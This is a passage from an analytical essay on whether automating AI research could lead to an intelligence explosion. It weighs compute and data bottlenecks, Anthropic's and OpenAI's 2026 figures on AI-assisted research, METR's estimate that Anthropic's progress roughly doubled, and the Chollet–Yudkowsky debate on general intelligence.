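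Kaplan's statement isn't evidence against a shortage of experimental compute, because a company can train a fairly modest final model after using far more compute on experiments. Consistent with this, Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Davidson adds that METR foresaw no bottlenecks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check METR's judgment.

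### The tasks left to people

Before full automation, the tasks that AI can't do may limit progress more than chips do. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli calculates the maximum speed of research if AI does unlimited amounts of the tasks it can do and people do the rest. If AI can do 90% of the work, the human researchers can all move to the remaining tenth, which then gets ten times as much human effort as before. If the tasks are perfect complements, research as a whole can go at most ten times faster. If more of one task can partly make up for less of another, the limit is about 370 times, using Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, the elasticity of substitution.

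These limits are generous because the calculation assumes every researcher can move to the remaining tasks without losing productivity. If those tasks require rare judgment, as choosing a research direction does, most researchers can't help with them and the real limit is lower.

The limit rises as AI takes over more tasks. To estimate how fast this happens, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Hardware would stay fixed in a software-driven explosion, so Tadepalli counts only the growth in the time horizon that comes from software, which Tadepalli estimates at a little under half.

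Progress accelerates only if both of Tadepalli's returns exceed 1. The estimates are 3.45 for widening the range of tasks AI can do and 1.07 for making AI cheaper to run, but both are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Only the efficiency return fell short in 37%, and only the task-range return fell short in 7%.

Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not a probability. The model leaves out experimental compute, which probably makes acceleration look too likely. It also assumes that an AI system can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, although a short decision can be harder to automate than a long piece of programming. The result still suggests that tasks that need humans will limit research only temporarily, if the length of the tasks AI can do keeps growing as it has since 2023.

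Buying more AI labor doesn't remove this limit while AI still lacks some research skills. Cunningham and colleagues describe a July 2026 test in which an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. It found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars. Improvements made by people cost about $2,500 for each 1%, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The agent's curve comes from a single run, so the exact point where progress leveled off is less certain than the overall pattern.

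### Buying more chips

One way to address a shortage of chips is to buy more with the income from better AI. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek model this economic loop in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), which treats AI as one sector of an economy whose parts feed back into one another. Cunningham and colleagues build on this model and point out that the loop through training compute and data could accelerate progress even without better algorithms. Investment in chips could also relieve a shortage of experimental compute that would otherwise stop the software loop.

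This is the best established way round a hardware limit, because companies have used it for years. The revenue of AI companies has grown about threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues say that so far the companies' spending has depended mainly on outside investment. There is little sign yet of the loop through the wider economy. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

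Buying chips is also slow. Epoch AI's estimates of the growth in AI computing capacity range from 2.6-fold to 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, a hundredfold increase takes about four to five years. Local opposition can add to the delay. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. So if labor and compute are strong complements, a shortage of compute would make research accelerate over years instead of months, but it would not hold research back forever.

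### Running out of data

Some apparent improvements in algorithms are really improvements in data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that this is true of most algorithmic progress. If so, a larger research workforce helps only if it can produce or find better data. Filtering web text more carefully looks like a one-time gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web-text datasets differed in training efficiency by no more than a factor of three, although the researchers who ran it claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. Researchers at Epoch AI, however, have argued that most algorithmic improvements let a model learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less likely.

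The proposed solution is synthetic data, meaning text or practice tasks that AI produces. It is most likely to work where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning already relies on such checks in mathematics and programming, and Davidson credits it with some of the recent speed-up in AI progress. AI could also write the problems and design the environments in which models practice, although Cunningham and colleagues say people are only beginning to learn how to do this well.

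The method is much less proven for skills that nobody can check quickly. Finding out whether a research direction was worth pursuing may take months and uses experimental compute. Davidson still expects that data limits would not stop an explosion. This is plausible for the parts of AI research with clear measures of success, but the evidence from mathematics and programming doesn't show whether it holds for the rest.

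### Training time and work that must be done in order

Large training runs currently last three months or more, and the proposed solution is to shorten them with better software. But the more a company uses a gain in efficiency to shorten training, the less it can use that gain to improve the next model. If training becomes 16 times more efficient on the same chips, the company can match its last model in 6 days instead of 96, or spend another 96 days training a much stronger one. It can also split the gain, with a 24-day run equivalent to four times the computation of the last one.

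A company can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the clearest success. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models helped as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But reasoning models need much more compute to run, which is a serious drawback if the same chips have to run a huge automated workforce.

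Some experiments also have to be done in order, because the result of one determines what the next should be. If a discovery takes twenty experiments in sequence and each lasts a week, it takes twenty weeks whether the company has ten researchers or ten million. The standard growth equation leaves out this minimum time, so in the equation a large enough workforce can make progress at any speed.

A series of experiments takes less time if researchers think faster between them or if each experiment is smaller. Small experiments also use less compute, but they are the most likely to miss improvements that appear only at scale. A company could instead run every possible follow-up experiment at the same time as the first, without waiting for results. If each experiment has two possible outcomes, running seven at once compresses three steps into one. Compressing ten steps would take 1,023 experiments,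 so this approach saves time only for a company with enough spare compute.

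## What AI companies' own records show

Models of self-improvement need real data, and since June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their research AI already does. Most of these figures are counts of AI's contributions or employees' estimates of how much it helps them. Far fewer show whether this help is making the companies' models improve faster, which the inference from human-level to dangerous AI depends on.

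### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before the company previewed its coding agent in February 2025. The typical engineer was merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026.

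Claude also needs less help than it did. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer doesn't know in advance what a solution looks like, it succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. A Claude model graded the sessions, so the increase is probably more reliable than either percentage on its own.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures time instead of code. In mid-August, the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Before June, its agents ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. An hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, because an agent can finish a day's programming in minutes or run all night on a task nobody would have paid a person to do.

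OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The milestone is well short of fully automating AI research, and the definition doesn't require the system to work unaided. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

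The agents do seem to have removed some everyday obstacles. Researchers at OpenAI now ask for technical help less often in one of the main channels for it, and a team that held office hours for people with broken experiments has stopped because so few came.

### Tests of research skill

Anthropic tests each model it releases on the same task, speeding up a program that trains a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original program is, so Anthropic cautions against reading it as a speed-up in real training. The results do show that Claude is superhuman at optimizing code when someone else has set the goal.

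A second experiment left more of the research to AI. Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. Small experiments are cheap, but their results may not hold at scale, as with the algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues studied.

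Anthropic considers Claude's main remaining weakness to be choosing what to work on. To measure one part of this skill, it found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

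It isn't hard to improve on a decision picked because it went badly. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If that rate applies to Mythos Preview, it would win about 42% of the time on an even mix of good and bad moments, and less if experienced researchers choose well more often than badly. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence that Claude's judgment is improving, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

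### How much faster people work

Uplift is how many times as much work people get done with AI as without it. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams to estimate theirs for the projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was about 4. In November 2025, heavy users had reported a median of 2 with Claude Opus 4.5, according to figures that the forum user wunan publicized. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October 2026, staff voting in informal polls put it at about 12 on average. The three polls asked different people in different ways, so they are better evidence that uplift has risen than of its size.

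People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. Using data from the first half of 2025, METR found that AI slowed experienced open-source programmers down by 20%, although they believed it had made them faster. Current tools are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' mistake is still a good reason not to rely on self-reports. METR (2026) tried to follow up with newer tools and more developers, but many declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. This probably made the measured benefit too small, and the problem gets worse as AI becomes more useful.

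METR also objected when Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence that its AI was safe. The company's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its review that May, METR replied that the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse and its framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because its own tests had shown that the model couldn't automate research in key fields. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

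If this criticism means that such a survey can't show that acceleration is small, it also means that a similar survey with a median answer of 4 can't show that acceleration is large. METR recommended larger samples and more detailed answer options. In a later survey of its own, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster people worked and how much more value they produced.

The speedup from AI can be larger than the gain in value, because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut a class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would presumably not have had someone spend four years on the job, so the fixes were worth less than four years of an engineer's work.

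The code figures allow a rough check that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between code and other work is 1, then eight times as much code, with no more of anything else, produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold and the uplift is 2. Code that nobody needed would lower the uplift further, while help with reading, planning and analysis would raise it. An uplift of 2 to 4 in spring 2026 is therefore plausible, but the code figures don't establish it.

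### Why a fourfold uplift is not fourfold progress

Even if the median answer of 4 was right, software would improve less than four times as fast, because people still need compute to test their ideas and AI assistance doesn't make the chips faster. Tadepalli uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in which four times the labor with the same compute makes software improve 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast.

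Models also become more capable because companies keep training them with more compute, so software accounts for only part of their progress. If software used to contribute half of all progress and software progress becomes 2.1 times as fast, overall progress becomes about 1.6 times as fast. If software contributed nearly all of it, as Kaplan's comments about recent Claude models suggest, the figure is closer to 2.1.

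Even this acceleration fades unless the uplift keeps growing, because faster research uses up the easier improvements sooner. With an r of 1, permanently multiplying research effort by 2.1 eventually makes software 2.1 times better than it would otherwise have been, which is a little more than one extra doubling. At Chan and colleagues' rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, a constant fourfold uplift gains the company about five months in total, and progress then returns to its old pace.

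Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the estimate that Anthropic's overall progress has doubled to infer how much more productive its labor has become. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic. If overall progress has doubled because of better software, software must be improving roughly 2 to 3 times as fast as before. If labor and experimental compute matter about equally, labor must be 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises this estimate to about 10 times because the researchers have been using up easy improvements for several months.

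Cotra means by this that every researcher at Anthropic gets ten days' work done in a day, which is worth far more than giving each of them nine assistants. Cotra notes that the result is close to the 12 that staff reported in October. The match is encouraging but not strong confirmation, since the poll was informal and Cotra considers substantially higher or lower figures plausible.

### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

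An uplift that grows as AI improves could sustain itself if it grows fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, with r at 1, research productivity would have to rise 15% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They estimate that it actually rises about 9% per point, which they get by spreading the fourfold uplift over 16 points (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09).

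The threshold is inversely proportional to r, the returns to research effort. The table shows how the threshold changes with r, and how much uplift over those 16 points would have been needed to reach it.

| Value of r | Gain needed per point | Uplift needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% | 16 |
| 1 | 15% | 9.4 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 4.6 |
| 1.9 | 8% | 3.4 |

If r is 1.5, the median answer of 4 falls just short of the threshold, and an answer of 5 would have passed. If r is 1.9, 4 is enough but 3 isn't. Estimates of r for AI software cover this whole range, and the survey isn't reliable to the nearest whole number.

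The October polls allow a rough update. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) uses a trend in which scores on Anthropic's version of the index have recently been rising by about 29 points a year, which would be about 17 points between March and October. If uplift rose from 4 to 12 over that time, each point raised it by about 6.7%, which is less than before and below every threshold in the table. So even a threefold rise in reported uplift is no sign that the loop has become strong enough to sustain itself. But the March survey and the October polls aren't really comparable, and this calculation depends on both.

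Even below the threshold, the loop adds to the effects of hiring and buying more chips, so progress could stay well above its old pace as long as all three continue.

### Whether progress has sped up

The best evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster comes from METR's October 2026 assessment. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, hiring and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR didn't test the unreleased models itself. It accepted free use of Anthropic's AI for the work but no payment.

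Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and the result can be graded, so it doesn't show that judgment or other open-ended abilities are improving as quickly.

The only detailed evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. The result depends heavily on the method chosen.

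| Method | Pace since late 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| The same, with other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's fit, with a one-time jump when Mythos appeared | 1.63 times, after the jump |

METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for its main analysis, but Brinsa points out that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes from changing assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks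 than other companies' are.

Anthropic's own estimates were similar. According to Brinsa, the company said in a public report in August that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below twofold, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR used one of the leading indicators in the private version to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

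The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the best sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. Cotra believes the company has crossed it. Shortly before going public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the models it had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

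Some acceleration on benchmarks is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain. The finding exceeded some specialists' expectations. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Rival explanations

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, but calls this a guess and says that other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers disagree about AI's share. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor.

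The simplest alternative is that Anthropic made one unusually large advance with Mythos and the underlying pace hasn't changed. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the scores of publicly released models are consistent with this. The scores of unreleased models are inconsistent with it because they keep rising faster than the old trend after the jump. The fit by dprkay, which allows for both a jump and a change of pace, still puts the later pace at 1.63 times the earlier one.

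Another possible explanation is that Anthropic had more resources. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but growth in the compute researchers use for experiments might have. Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's share, less than half, depends on experiment compute having grown along with uplift. Even then, AI would be indirectly responsible for some of the extra progress, because making researchers more productive gave Anthropic a reason to buy more chips for them. But it would be a mistake to expect the same acceleration with a fixed amount of hardware.

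Comparing companies raises a more serious challenge. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that was still active when METR published its findings, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025. Anthropic may just have learned to train reasoning models on a large scale a year after OpenAI did.

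This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI assistance were important at first. It could also account for the faster pace continuing, since OpenAI's models kept improving at their new rate after 2024. METR believes AI assistance had become the main cause by October 2026, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. Further acceleration in 2027 without another new training method would support METR's view. A steady pace wouldn't settle the question, because AI's help might be growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements.

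OpenAI published further figures in November 2026, which Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, regards as evidence against METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of AI coding tools had grown by about 900% since July, and lines of code per contributor had risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. Grendel1209 argues that if AI had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, we would expect a similar effect at a competitor with models nearly as good.

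If compute rather than labor were now limiting OpenAI's research, we would expect the number of experiments to stay flat, as it has. The flat count is weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because researchers with better tools might run larger experiments or choose them more carefully. OpenAI warns that the tasks hardest to automate will increasingly determine how fast research goes, and that compute may too.

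Researchers could distinguish between these explanations much better if they had the evidence that METR saw but couldn't publish. According to Bot Mutiny, this included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show competitors how to go faster. OpenAI has said that governments should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. The most useful figures would be yearly estimates of algorithmic efficiency, alongside the labor and experimental compute used to improve it, because these would help separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips and staff.

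## Whether skill at AI research carries over to other abilities

The records of Anthropic and OpenAI mostly concern AI research and the programming that goes into it. The inference from human-level to dangerous AI is about most intellectual work, so it depends on the assumption that as AI gets better at AI research, it also gets better at nearly everything else. Chalmers treated this as a separate claim about a link between the ability that explodes (G) and the abilities people care about (H), and he left open how strong that link is.

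The assumption doesn't require one system to be good at both AI research and other tasks. The engineers who built AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, couldn't play Go at anything like its level. Similarly, an AI system with no talent for medicine or negotiation might design a successor that has it. But for the assumption to hold, AI research has to keep producing methods that improve other abilities fast enough to justify the word "soon".

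### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued in his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that general intelligence does not exist. He held that the intelligence of an octopus or a human is specialized in being that animal. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it is adapted to a body with hands and a moving head. Children who grow up without human culture never fully acquire language. On this view, most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in tools, books and institutions, and improving the brain alone would help as little as speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory.

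Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied nine days later in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He considered the theorem true but irrelevant, because "all possible problems" includes problems in worlds without any patterns, and our world has many patterns.

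His example is predicting a coin that may be biased. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is right for only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession adjusts to the flips so far. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is about 67% after 150 heads and 75 tails. It would adapt just as well to a coin that nearly always landed tails. A person is even more general and would notice if the coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule would settle on a one-third chance of heads for every flip. None of these methods beats guessing on a fair coin, but some work in many more situations than others.

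Yudkowsky replied to the octopus example that people have walked on the Moon, which is also far from the surroundings they evolved in. On children raised without culture, he argued that nearly every child in human prehistory grew up among other people, so there was no evolutionary pressure for a brain that could develop alone. A designed machine might not need the same upbringing. In his view, Chollet had shown that a mind needs some experience to learn a task, but not that it needs a lot or that getting it takes years. AlphaGo Zero surpassed everything people had learned about Go after playing against itself for three days, without any record of human games.

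The reply succeeds against the idea that bodies and culture keep intelligence near the human level. As Yudkowsky pointed out, a similar argument would show that people can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Part of Chollet's case is also out of date. He could fairly describe the AI of 2017 as extremely specialized, but a single language model will now attempt almost any task a person can put into words, and it has absorbed a good deal of human culture from its training text.

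However, the Go example supports less than Yudkowsky wanted. A computer can simulate Go perfectly and always knows who won, so the program could practice on millions of games without contact with the outside world. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect a sharp difference between Go and reasoning in general. One answer is that most work doesn't provide feedback so quickly or easily, and AI progress since then suggests that this matters a great deal.

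### Intelligence as a society

A more recent objection also starts from the social side of intelligence, but its proponents expect a different kind of explosion. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the picture of a single mind that improves itself until it is godlike. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. Evans et al. expect the next leap to come from billions of people and even more AI agents working together, with intelligence "growing like a city".

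Their main experimental evidence comes from the reasoning of individual models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate, in which different perspectives question and correct one another. When researchers strengthened this pattern, accuracy on hard problems improved. The pattern emerged when training rewarded the models only for correct answers.

This shows that one model reasons better when it argues with itself, but it doesn't show that a single system can't have broad abilities. Groups also have drawbacks. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky mentions a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters.

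Much of the plural view is compatible with the inference. A company running millions of copies of a model has a society of agents, and if that society gets better at AI research, the feedback loop can work as it would for a single mind. The plural view is a stronger objection to the assumption that skill at AI research carries over to other abilities. If the ability to run a hospital or a court depends on roles, rules and trust among many participants, better algorithms supply only part of it, and the rest may develop only as fast as institutions can change. AI agents could probably reorganize themselves much faster than people do, but Evans and colleagues expect people to remain part of these institutions.

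### When only some abilities feed the loop

Cunningham and colleagues turn the question into a model by splitting AI's capabilities in two. Narrow capabilities are the ones that help to improve algorithms. Broad capabilities are the ones that matter to the wider economy. Better algorithms can raise both, but only narrow capabilities feed back into research. Algorithmic efficiency therefore accelerates under the same condition as in their baseline model, except that a narrow loop, which runs only through narrow capabilities, replaces the core loop. For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, a third term has to go into the sum:

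direct loop + narrow loop + change in pass-through > 1

Pass-through is the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when efficiency rises by 1%. The third term measures how pass-through changes as efficiency improves. If pass-through stays constant, the term is zero, and broad capabilities accelerate whenever efficiency does.

Suppose the two loops add up to 1.2, but pass-through falls by 0.3% for every 1% gain in efficiency. The sum for broad capabilities is then 0.9. Once the software is a thousand times more efficient, the company's researchers would see an explosion, with efficiency growing about four times as fast as at the start, but its customers would see broad capabilities growing half as fast as they did at first.

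Cunningham and colleagues think that pass-through could fall if some abilities run short of data. Training on the usual scale might be enough for AI to surpass people at optimizing algorithms, a well-defined task that computers already do well, but not at messier practical work. Their best guess for the third term is still close to zero, because capabilities have risen steadily with computation over many orders of magnitude. The evidence for that steady rise comes from benchmarks, which consist mostly of tasks that someone can grade, so it might not show a slowdown in abilities that are hard to grade.

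Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the line between narrow and broad capabilities is also less clear than the model suggests. An acceleration in narrow capabilities would probably include mathematics, most programming and other easily checked tasks, which already make up a good deal of intellectual work.

### Growth spurts

Even the narrow loop can stall, because the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe end when the parts of training that AI can't improve make up most of the cost. The possible gain therefore depends on how much of the cost AI can reduce. The table shows the largest gain in training efficiency if AI made the parts it can improve free and nothing else changed. It also shows how long the same gain would take if efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace.

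| Share of training compute that AI can reduce | Largest gain in efficiency | Time at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4.5 months |
| 90% | 10-fold | 15 months |
| 99% | 100-fold | 2.5 years |

Only the last case could compress years of progress into months. A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its limit. If the code that runs on a company's chips already achieves half the speed the hardware allows, its speed can at most double. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may keep improving.

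Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with research whose results take little compute to check, such as making a finished model run faster. They expect it to help less with new model architectures, because testing those properly takes large training runs. If a spurt of progress stalls on this slower work, it can resume once AI learns to help there. But if broad abilities depend mainly on the slower work, a spurt could make models much cheaper to train without making them much more useful outside research.

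### Mathematics and mugs

The AI of late 2026 is hard to reconcile with the view that abilities rise together. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had gone unsolved for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). In June, the best model solved only six or seven of ten research-level maths problems (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*).

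Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within a day, the community that maintains Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the proof was correct and that it proved the right statement, as 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026) reports. The prose version is more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge hasn't released it. The mathematicians Terence Tao and James Maynard expect the ideas will take time to understand. But nobody had to understand them to establish that the proof works, a great advantage for AI that few other kinds of work offer.

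Four days after the announcement, a team at Google published a test on which the leading models still make mistakes that most people wouldn't. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 86%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

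That drop is less dramatic than it looks, because a small error rate is enough to produce a fall of roughly this size. Something that succeeds 97% of the time succeeds four times in a row about 89% of the time. The questions are also not a representative sample of easy tasks, since Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts and the mistake would strike people as absurd. The test shows that such failures exist, but it can't show how often they occur in everyday use.

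An AI agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a twenty-step job correctly only 54% of the time if nothing catches its mistakes. In programming, a mistake often makes the program crash or fail a test, so the agent can try again. An agent that misreads a chart while writing a business report gets no error message. A model that is reliable at AI research can therefore still be unreliable at office work.

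Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual questions than with text. Reasoning at length is one of the skills behind their success in mathematics, and it doesn't seem to transfer well to seeing. Models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people. But Kelly and colleagues found large differences between models. On the consistency measure, the models they highlight ranged from 19% to 92%, so better models can be far more reliable at simple tasks too.

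None of this directly tests the assumption, because models didn't become good at mathematics by first becoming good at AI research. Chan and colleagues credit fast, checkable feedback for recent progress in both mathematics and programming. The pattern of 2026 is evidence that abilities improve at different rates depending on how easily someone can check the results. It doesn't show what would happen to the abilities that improve more slowly if AI did the research on them.

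### What unevenness does to "human-level"

If abilities improve separately, there is no single moment when AI reaches the human level. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, criticizes the habit of ranking all minds on one line from less to more intelligent. It argues that a capable system will sometimes fail at something obvious, and that such a failure doesn't disprove its general ability. It also argues that an excellent score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, doesn't establish that a system is capable elsewhere. So neither success with the Riemann hypothesis nor failure with the coffee mugs is good evidence about whether AI can run a company.

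Unevenness also affects what the inference claims, because whether human-level AI comes before superhuman AI depends on how "human-level" is defined. Suppose ten abilities reach the human level one at a time, in years 1 to 10, and each becomes far superhuman three years later. If "human-level" means matching people at most of the ten (six), AI is human-level in year 6 and far superhuman at most of them three years later, in year 9. If it means matching people at all ten, AI isn't human-level until year 10, a year after it becomes far superhuman at most of them.

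A stricter definition of human-level AI makes the inference to superhuman AI more reliable, because an AI that meets the definition will already be far beyond the human level in more abilities. The inference also becomes less informative, since most of the change will have happened by then. Someone who waits for the last weakness to disappear before worrying about superhuman AI may wait too long.

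### Whether better research would close the gaps

A system skilled at AI research could use that skill to close gaps in its other abilities. If a model can't count mugs, a strong enough research system could find out why, produce suitable training pictures and fix the problem. This is plausible for most of the failures in *Humanity's First Exam*, since the questions have definite answers that a computer can grade. The visual weakness is therefore probably temporary.

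Skill at AI research carries over less easily to abilities that depend on slow feedback. Chan and colleagues contrast AI research, in which agents can quickly test a change and see whether it worked, with biology, where progress may depend on experiments that are slower, more expensive and harder to interpret. A research system can't gain experience from such experiments by writing better code, but it might find a way to learn from less experience. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system, while trying to raise its benchmark scores, could discover highly efficient learning methods that let a model keep updating itself as it works. Progress in a narrow area could then quickly spread to many other abilities. We know that learning this efficient is possible because people can become competent at a new job within months.

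Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a narrow system would get that far. Agents that are good at measurable improvements may be much worse at major breakthroughs. A method for learning efficiently in unfamiliar surroundings would be a major breakthrough, so a narrow system may lack the skill to discover the method that would close its gaps.

This doubt is strongest for AI like that of 2026, which is still worse than people at choosing what to work on. It is much weaker once AI research is fully automated, because AI could then use whatever methods have raised broad abilities so far and direct an enormous workforce at each remaining weakness. Other abilities would very likely keep improving, and many would improve faster than they do now. But abilities that depend on slowly gathered real-world experience could still lag well behind research skill, unless the automated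 researchers found a way for AI to learn from much less experience.

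## Superhuman AI without self-improvement

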